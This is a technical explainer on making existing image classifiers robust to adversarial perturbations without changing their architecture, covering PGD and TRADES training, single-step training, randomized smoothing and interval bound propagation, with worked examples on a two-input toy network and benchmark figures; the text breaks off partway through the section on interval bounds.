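# Robust training of existing deep networks without changing their architecture

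## What robust training does and what counts as leaving the network unchanged

Robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that small changes in the input do not change the output much. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which score each possible class and pick the one with the highest score. Ordinary training fits a classifier to its training examples but does not constrain its output on nearby inputs. A network can therefore do well on a test set and still misclassify an image that looks the same as one it classifies correctly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

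The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values by 0.007, a change that a person can't see. On the input scale of GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, this is the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

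Goodfellow and colleagues chose the direction of each shift by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is large when the network is wrong. They moved every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. They explained that such small shifts have a large effect because they add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size a, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·a·n. With ε = 0.007, a = 0.01 and 100,000 inputs, the sum rises by 7, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the problem. Mądry and Kolter, in their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack".

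### The perturbation set and the worst-case loss

Before training against such changes, one has to say which changes count. The perturbation set is the set of all inputs into which an adversary may turn the original input x. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε:

$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}$$

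The ℓ∞ ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same". A common radius for colour images is 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures how visible attacks of that size are with LPIPS, a score of perceptual distance between two images. The attacked images averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG re-encoding and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A close look reveals the change in a minority of images. Other sets of changes are possible, such as small rotations or a uniform shift in brightness, but the ℓ∞ ball is the default below.

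The worst-case loss is the largest loss the network has anywhere in the perturbation set. Robust training tries to make it small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem that later work has largely kept:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \Big]$$

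Here f is the network and θ its parameters, that is, its weights. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The inner maximum is an attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the input in the set on which the network does worst. The outer minimum is the trainer's: adjust the weights so that even this worst input has a low loss. (The version in Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020), in *PaRoT*, takes the maximum over training examples as well, where Mądry and colleagues take the mean.)

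Robust training minimizes the maximum loss over the set because minimizing the average can leave a network vulnerable to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried something close to the average on handwritten digits. A network trained on digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of digits attacked by their gradient method, while a network of the same kind trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9%. If the worst-case cross-entropy for an input is below ln 2 (about 0.693), it also guarantees that no allowed change can flip the prediction, because the correct class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the set.

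A network small enough to work out by hand makes all this concrete, and later sections use it again. It has two inputs and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in such networks, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

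The output m is the margin, the correct class's score minus the other class's score, so the prediction is right when m is positive. For the original input (0.5, 0.4), h₁ = 0.9, h₂ = 0.1 and the clean margin is 0.3.

Now let ε = 0.1, so that x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never below 0.7, which means that the first ReLU always passes its input through. The second one switches on or off depending on which input is larger:

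- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5. It is lowest at x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1, and highest at x₂ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.
- If x₁ < x₂, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Both inputs are then at least 0.4 and at most 0.5, so the margin stays between 0.3 and 0.5.

The true range of the margin is therefore 0.1 to 0.5, and the network classifies every input in the perturbation set correctly. With two classes, the cross-entropy at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss is 0.554 at the original input and 0.644 in the worst case.

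### Why the inner maximum is hard, and two ways round it

The toy network took two cases because one of its ReLUs could be on or off. With n such ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, each a separate linear problem. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs each, so a naive search would have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Their solver handled these networks by postponing the case splits and discarding many ReLUs. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

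*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts the argument of Katz and colleagues to show that computing the worst-case loss is also hard. Approximation can be hard too, even when changes are measured by the sum of the absolute values of their coordinates (the ℓ1 norm). For that measure, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest change that fools a network with n neurons.

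These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, and a particular network may be much easier. But training needs an answer for every example on every pass through the data. Even when checking a finished network, hard cases often can't be solved within a reasonable compute budget, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

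So practical methods replace the maximum with an estimate. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, sets out the options besides exact search: a gradient-based search gives a lower bound on the maximum, and a convex relaxation (a simpler problem whose solutions include all the real ones) gives an upper bound. In symbols,

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{ver}}$$

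where x_adv is the worst input that a search has found and L_ver is a loss computed from bounds.

The left side holds because no input in the set has a loss above the maximum, so a search that misses the worst input underestimates the maximum loss. In the toy network, a search that stopped at (0.5, 0.35) would give a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598, below the true maximum of 0.644. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the panda attack in small steps and moves the input back into the set whenever it leaves.

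The right side takes one more step. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins. If m_j is the correct class's score minus that of class j, the loss is

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Big)$$

and it rises whenever any margin falls. Suppose one has, for each margin, a lower limit that no input in the set can violate, which is what a sound bound means. Putting all these limits into the formula gives a loss at least as large as the true worst case. It can be too large because the limits themselves are loose, and also because two margins may reach their lowest values at different inputs, so that no single input is as bad as the formula assumes. Say a bounding method returned −0.05 as the lower limit for the toy network's margin. That limit would be sound, since the true minimum is 0.1. But L_ver would be 0.718, above ln 2, and the input would go unproved even though the network is right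 everywhere.

Training to lower the underestimate makes the known attacks fail, but a better attack might still succeed. Lowering the overestimate yields a proof once it is low enough, because the true value cannot be higher. However, this also penalizes the network for failures that cannot happen. That is probably part of the reason why networks trained with this bound-based approach, known as certified training, do far worse on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones. Kaulen and colleagues treat this drop in performance as the central trade-off of the field.

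### Clean, attack and certified accuracy

Measures of a trained network's robustness can also be underestimates or overestimates. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack might cause more misclassifications. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct across the whole perturbation set. It is a lower bound, because the verifier may fail to find a proof even when no adversarial example exists. Many papers report the corresponding errors, which are 100% minus each accuracy. The error corresponding to certified accuracy is called verified error.

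On the same test inputs with the same ε, these three have a fixed order:

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \text{attack error} \;\le\; \text{verified error}$$

An input's perturbation set includes the original input. If the network gets the original wrong, the attacker can leave it unchanged, so every clean error is also an attack error. If an attack finds an input in the set that the network gets wrong, no sound verifier can prove the set safe, so every attack error is also a verified error.

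In Ayers and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained small convolutional network had a clean error of 1.4%, a PGD error of 2.4% and a verified error of 100% at ε = 0.1. Its true worst-case error could therefore be anywhere from 2.4% to 100%. After training on interval bounds, the three figures were 2.0%, 2.4% and 12.8%. The PGD error was unchanged, but the range of possible values for the true error had shrunk to about ten points, which the PGD error alone would not show.

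Error under attack cannot be lower than clean error if both are measured on the same inputs and the attacker may leave an input unchanged, which also gives a quick check on published figures. In another experiment, Ayers and colleagues retrained an existing MNIST network and reported a clean error of 2.88% but a PGD error of 1.47%. They don't explain the discrepancy, and the 1.47% is best left out of comparisons.

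Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, so two certified accuracies are comparable only if their verifiers are comparable. Kaulen and colleagues define certified accuracy through complete verification, a search that, given enough time, determines whether the network is robust at each input. Ayers and colleagues computed bounds in a single pass, which may fail to certify inputs that a longer search would prove robust.

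### What stays the same and what may change

Here, leaving the architecture unchanged means that the layers, the connections between them and the code that runs the network on an input stay the same. The weights, the loss and the training loop may change. Software that calls the model needs no edits after robust training.

Early tools with guarantees did not allow this. DiffAI, a 2018 system for training on bounds, requires users to define their model in its own classes. Ayers and colleagues, who built PaRoT in response, report that users must also rewrite their model to use code for other certified methods, including the dual-optimisation approach to which Wong and Kolter's well-known method belongs. The team must then keep two definitions of the same network in step, and if someone else has already trained the network, the team must copy its weights over by hand. A tool can avoid both problems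 by reading the model's own computation graph, the framework's record of operations and the tensors passing between them, as long as it supports every operation in that graph.

Another approach builds robustness into the layers. If no layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a fixed factor, the product of these factors limits how much a change in the input can move the output. In the toy network, the first layer can double a change (each hidden unit adds or subtracts two inputs) and the output can double it again, so the bound allows a shift of 0.1 to move the margin by up to 0.4. This is too loose to prove robustness to that shift when the clean margin is 0.3. Networks with norm-limited layers keep these factors small by design, which works well for a new network but usually doesn't help with an existing one.

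Some training recipes include changes to the architecture. Kaulen and colleagues describe a widely used recipe for certified training that combines special initialisation and regularisation with BatchNorm layers, which rescale values using statistics of the data. Initialisation and regularisation are training choices, but adding BatchNorm to a network that lacks it changes the architecture. Keeping the architecture fixed can also limit robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying clean inputs does, so a network just large enough for its original task may be too small to withstand such attacks.

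Here, a wrapper is software that adds robust training or robust prediction to an existing model without modifying the model itself. Attack-based training runs a search such as PGD on each training input and trains the network on the adversarial inputs it finds. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The network's own code stays the same, but each prediction takes many runs. According to the lecture notes *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the guarantee is probabilistic and covers changes of limited Euclidean length instead of the ℓ∞ ball. Bound-based training, which PaRoT adds to TensorFlow models, passes sound bounds through the computation graph and trains on the resulting loss.

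## Training on attacks and predicting under noise

Attack-based training needs only a model's class scores and the gradient of the loss, which frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute automatically. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's predictions. Both methods therefore work with almost any differentiable network, including one with operations that no bounding tool supports. Of the two, only smoothing gives a guarantee. The guarantee applies to the vote over predictions on noisy copies of the input, so software that used to call the model has to call the voting procedure instead.

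### PGD training

In PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, the training loop does the following for every batch:

1. Start each attack at a random point in the input's perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value. For images, also clip to the valid range of pixel values. This is the projection.
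4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken k steps.
5. Update the weights as in ordinary training, using the attacked inputs with the original labels.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where t counts the steps and Π moves a point to the nearest one in the perturbation set. Using only the sign means that a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. In an ℓ∞ ball this makes sense, because moving one pixel doesn't use up any of the allowance for the others.

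At the toy network's original input, (0.5, 0.4), both ReLUs are on and the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5. The loss doesn't depend on x₁ there, and it rises as x₂ falls. One step with α = 0.1 reaches (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is at its true minimum of 0.1. With α = 0.04, the attack passes through x₂ = 0.36 and 0.32, then overshoots to 0.28 before the projection brings it back to 0.3.

From other starting points, one step isn't enough. At (0.42, 0.48) the second ReLU is off and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, so the attack lowers both inputs. A step of 0.1 followed by the projection gives (0.4, 0.38), where the margin is still 0.26. The second ReLU is on at this point, which changes the gradient, and a second step reaches the minimum margin of 0.1 at (0.4, 0.3).

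The toy network's output layer multiplies h₁ by 1 and h₂ by −1 and adds −0.5. Suppose training adjusts only these three numbers, with a learning rate of 0.1. One update on the attacked input (0.5, 0.3) changes them to about 1.04, −0.99 and −0.45, which raises the margin at that input from 0.1 to 0.18. The lowest margin in the set is then 0.175, at (0.4, 0.3). Because an update can change which input is worst, PGD training runs a new attack on every batch instead of attacking the data once in advance.

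If the attack has found the maximum and the loss is smooth, Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step against the weight gradient at the attacked input lowers the worst-case loss, unless that gradient is zero. PGD may miss the maximum, and ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere, so the case for the method rests mostly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at points far from one another, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

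Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. A batch with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten steps. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, cite two earlier efforts on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each took dozens or hundreds of GPUs and more than a week.

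Their own method avoids the search. It adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|_1^2$$

The ℓ1 norm suits ℓ∞ attacks because moving every coordinate by ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For the toy network, that sum is 0.851 at the original input, so the predicted worst-case loss is 0.554 + 0.085 = 0.639, close to the true 0.644. To avoid differentiating the gradient, Finlay and Oberman estimate its size from the difference between two nearby losses. They trained ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, about 50% longer than ordinary training, and report robustness competitive with PGD training. The method's weakness is that a ReLU network can bend sharply just outside the region where its gradient is small, so they also tested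 their models with attacks that don't use gradients.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

PGD training fits the network only to attacked inputs. TRADES, a 2019 method named after the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, keeps the loss on the original input and adds a penalty for output that changes nearby:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

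D measures how far the class probabilities at x′ differ from those at x. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training. Raising β makes the output vary less across the perturbation set but lowers accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. *DeepRobust* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the manual of a PyTorch library, gives the same two terms without β.

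The toy network gives the correct class a probability of 57.4% at the original input and 52.5% at the worst one. The divergence between these predictions is only 0.0049, compared with a clean loss of 0.554, so β has to be well above 1 for the penalty to have much effect in a case like this. The penalty also doesn't depend on the label. At (0.5, 0.5) the margin improves to 0.5, but the divergence is almost the same, at 0.0048. TRADES therefore discourages change in either direction, whereas PGD training penalizes only changes that raise the loss. The TRADES search can't start exactly at x, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

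On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack accuracy, a WideResNet-34-10 (34 is the depth and 10 the width) trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an attack accuracy of 53.08%. Mądry and colleagues' network of the same architecture has 87.14% and 44.04%. The loss probably doesn't account for the whole nine-point difference in attack accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 53.42% in 2020 by stopping plain PGD training before the network overfitted, although their network was larger. With any loss, it's worth tracking attack accuracy on held-out data and keeping the weights from when it peaked.

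### Single-step training and its collapse

The version that needs the least computation takes a single step of about ε, the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. A batch takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. Li and colleagues note that starting this step at a random point improves robustness significantly. A PreActResNet-18 trained that way has an attack accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. The gap is wider on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 gets 26.24% from single-step training and the two ResNet-50 entries trained on multi-step attacks get 29.22% and 34.96%.

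Single-step training can also fail without warning, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the particular step the attack takes, and its output becomes very uneven inside the perturbation set. Suppose that along the attack direction the margin is 0.3 at the original input, −0.2 halfway and 0.5 at the full distance. A single full step lands on 0.5, so the training loss is low, but an attack with smaller steps would find the error halfway.

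When training collapses, accuracy against the single-step attack jumps while accuracy against PGD falls towards zero. The training loss alone doesn't reveal this because it goes down. Running about ten PGD steps on one held-out batch after each pass through the data takes little compute and detects the collapse. Training can then resume from the last good weights with more attack steps or a smaller ε.

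The risk of collapse grows with the radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The paper's single-step baseline, N-FGSM, adds extra noise before the step to make collapse less likely.

At ε = 8/255, single-step N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy under attack, against 23.78% for ten-step training. At 16/255, the results were 10.30% and 10.93%. At 32/255, N-FGSM collapsed to 0.00%, while ten-step training reached 4.13%. Adding a regularizer designed to prevent collapse raised the single-step result to 3.46%. At common radii, then, single-step training is only slightly less accurate under attack than ten-step training, as long as someone monitors it for collapse.

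### What the libraries need from the user

Several libraries package these training loops, and they differ in how much they need to know about the model.

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the user wraps the model, its loss, optimizer, input shape and number of classes in a classifier object, then passes that object and an attack to a trainer. TensorFlow's Neural Structured Learning has a wrapper for Keras models that multiplies the loss on a perturbed input by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. The user compiles and fits the wrapped model as usual, but must include the labels with the inputs because the attack needs them.

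MadryLab's robustness library accepts a user's own PyTorch module as well as its built-in architectures. The user sets the norm, radius, step size and number of steps, and calls one training function. To use data from outside the built-in datasets, the user must also write a small dataset class. For training alone, the model can stay almost as it is, though the forward method in the library's example accepts extra arguments. For full compatibility, the user has to edit the model's code so that the forward method supports three options, which return the activations of the second-last layer or replace a ReLU.

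AdverTorch makes the fewest assumptions about the user's model and loss. According to *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), an attack works with any prediction function and any loss that accepts its output. For training, however, version 0.1 has only an example script for MNIST, because training algorithms varied too much to package neatly. DeepRobust has classes for single-step, PGD and TRADES training, but its manual lists only two datasets and a few supported image networks, such as ResNet-18 and VGG. Robust-ai, a smaller PyTorch library for binary image classification, runs only on a GPU. It takes the user's model, optimizer, loss and ε, and has classes for PGD-style training and TRADES.

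The documentation for robustness, AdverTorch and DeepRobust goes back to 2019 and 2020, so anyone adopting one of them should first test it against a current version of PyTorch. The attack is also short enough to write by hand:

```python
def pgd(model, x, y, eps, alpha, steps):
    x_adv = (x + torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)).clamp(0, 1)
    for _ in range(steps):
        x_adv.requires_grad_(True)
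        loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x_adv), y)
        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)
        x_adv = x_adv.detach() + alpha * grad.sign()
        x_adv = torch.min(torch.max(x_adv, x - eps), x + eps).clamp(0, 1)
    return x_adv
```

The training loop then computes its loss on `model(pgd(...))` instead of `model(x)`, and nothing else changes. This code assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. If the data pipeline rescales images before they reach the model, ε, α and the clipping limits need the same rescaling, or the attack will use the wrong radius.

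### How robust attack-trained networks are

RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows some of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255. The parameter counts follow from the layer widths.

| Network | Parameters | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
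| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 36 million | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |

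The top-ranked WideResNet-94-16 dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first. This may be partly because the leaderboard is updated slowly. As of August 2025, RobustBench's code had last changed in March of that year, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Extra data and network size both matter a great deal. In a 2020 paper, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without additional data and 65.87% with it. In a 2021 paper, three networks trained on the same 100 million synthetic images scored 58.50% (PreActResNet-18), 63.38% (WideResNet-28-10) and 66.10% (WideResNet-70-16). Someone who must keep a small network can therefore still gain from more data, but will probably not get close to the top of the table.

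*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the work behind the leading entry, used over 10²² arithmetic operations across hundreds of training runs. It extrapolates from these runs that reaching human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 by scaling up current methods would take an impractical amount of compute. The human baseline is uncertain because it came from only three people.

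Attack training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture and finds losses of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The table shows a smaller loss of 2.6 points for the WideResNet-28-10, but the robust network had 20 million extra images that the ordinary one did not.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists ImageNet results at half the radius, 4/255. Swin-L, a vision transformer with about 197 million parameters, has the best attack accuracy, 59.68%, and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. Among smaller networks, the best ResNet-50 has an attack accuracy of 34.96% and the best ResNet-18 has 25.32%. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and an attack accuracy of zero.

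These figures are relevant to anyone fine-tuning a large pretrained image model, because PGD training can start from existing weights as easily as from random ones. The leading Swin-L entry uses a method based on masked image modelling, a form of pretraining in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, also identifies larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L as a source of recent gains on ImageNet. The paper describes the computation needed to run attacks during training as the main obstacle to further progress. A user whose network has a standard architecture may be able to avoid most of that computation by starting from the trained weights that RobustBench distributes for many entries. Any further training on the user's own data should still include attacks, because ordinary training does nothing to preserve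 robustness.

Modifying a trained network to make it more robust has worked less well. One method inserts an operator that suppresses small variations in the activations. It raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operator reduced it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's accuracy.

Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, either. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes later findings that PGD training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. Croce and colleagues tested three ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% of the images correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Croce and colleagues add that attack training does help on average across a wider range of corruptions.

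### Randomized smoothing

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness, because these often make gradients harder to follow without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues note an exception for methods with provable guarantees. Randomized smoothing, one such method, takes a vote over the network's predictions on copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate.

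The guarantee is easiest to derive with two classes. Let p be the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy of x as A, and suppose p is above one half, so A wins the vote. An attacker shifts x by δ, which has Euclidean length r, and the noisy copies shift with it. We need to bound how far this can lower the probability of A.

For any point z, the shift multiplies the probability density by

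$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x) - r^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

so a point becomes more likely the further it lies from x in the direction of δ. Nothing is known about the network except p. In the worst case its class boundary lies where the shift does the most damage, with A on the points that lose the most probability. These are all the points up to some cut-off along δ, with the other class beyond it.

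Let Φ(u) be the share of a standard normal distribution below u, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A's side to hold a share p of the original copies, the cut-off must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift moves the centre of the noise r closer to the cut-off, and A's share becomes

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

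No shift shorter than R can change the vote, whatever the network's internal structure. The same formula holds for more than two classes if p is above one half, because one can treat all the other classes as one.

For the toy network with σ = 0.1, about 93.3% of noisy copies of (0.5, 0.4) have a positive margin, which gives R ≈ 0.15. The nearest input that the network gets wrong lies just past (0.5, 0.25), also 0.15 away. The bound is nearly tight here because the class boundary near the input is nearly a straight line, as in the worst case.

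For images, the Euclidean guarantee becomes much smaller when converted to the ℓ∞ norm. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions has corners at a Euclidean distance of ε√d, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the guarantee covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.32/√3072 ≈ 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. To cover 8/255, R would have to be 1.74. With σ = 0.25, p would then have to be within about two parts in a trillion of 1. With σ = 1, p = 0.96 would be enough, but noise that strong overwhelms an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Smoothing is therefore a good choice when Euclidean distance is the right measure of change, but not for the ℓ∞ radii common in attack training.

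### Tolerating the noise and paying for the votes

An ordinary network usually does badly on noisy copies, which leaves p too low for a useful radius. The simplest remedy is noise training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training input and keeps its label. It takes about as much computation as ordinary training because it involves no search. Finlay and Oberman point out that noise training is equivalent to penalizing the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient, so it is closely related to their method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved the radius formula in 2019, used noise training to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

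Denoised smoothing leaves even the weights unchanged. It places a denoiser, a second network that removes noise from images, in front of the frozen classifier. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form one function, and the proof depends only on that function's p. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can serve as the denoiser without further training. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with an existing classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at the same radius of 0.5. This is the most direct way to get a guarantee for a network that can't be retrained. On a 224 × 224 colour image, however, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.33/255, a twelfth of the radius that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

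In practice, the user has to estimate p from a finite number of votes. The usual procedure picks the winning class from a small first sample, then draws a second, larger sample to compute a lower confidence limit for p. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Suppose the user accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. If 900 of 1,000 votes are for A, the lower limit is about 0.87 and R falls from 0.32 to 0.28. With 9,000 of 10,000 votes for A, R is 0.31.

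The number of copies also caps the radius. If all n copies vote for A, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is then about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR image would take about four trillion copies, all voting for A.

Finlay and Oberman write that each prediction usually requires many tens of thousands of model evaluations. A network that classifies 10,000 images per second would need ten seconds to certify one input with 100,000 noisy copies, and a denoiser adds computation for each copy. A user who wants only the vote, without a certified radius, needs far fewer copies.

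## How guaranteed bounds are computed through a network

An attack can miss an adversarial example even on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts at ε = 0.1, failed to make a small convolutional network misclassify a handwritten "eight". An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network labelled "two".

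Bound propagation encloses the whole perturbation set in a simple shape, such as a box, instead of searching it for bad inputs. For each operation in the network, it then computes a new shape that contains everything the operation could output. The last shape contains every margin the network can produce on the set. It usually also contains margins the network can't produce, and the methods below differ mainly in how many of these they include.

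### From one operation to a whole network

Let Z be a shape that contains every possible input to an operation f. A rule for f takes Z and returns another shape, F(Z). The rule is sound if

$$f(z) \in F(Z) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

Suppose a second operation g follows f and has a sound rule G. If x lies in the starting shape X, then f(x) lies in F(X), and so g(f(x)) lies in G(F(X)). The same argument extends to any number of operations. Proving the rule sound once for each type of operation is therefore enough to guarantee the bounds for any network built from those operations. This includes networks with branches and skip connections, as long as the tool computes the shapes of all an operation's inputs before applying its rule.

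Ayers and colleagues present this argument using abstract interpretation, a general theory for describing infinitely many behaviours with a finite representation. DiffAI, the system that required users to rewrite their models, is also based on abstract interpretation, as Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) explain in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, so a computed bound can be slightly wrong, which matters when a margin is very close to zero. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that is also sound for floating-point arithmetic.

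### Boxes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value. For an affine layer, which computes Wz + d with a weight matrix W and a bias d, it is easier to work with the centre c of each interval and its radius r, half the interval's width:

$$c' = Wc + d, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The rule for the radius holds because the weighted sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits, and smallest when these are reversed. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so applying the function to both limits of the input gives the limits of the output.

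In the toy network, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the inputs to the two ReLUs. Their centres are 0.9 and 0.1, and both have radius 0.2:

- z₁ lies in [0.7, 1.1], and so does h₁.
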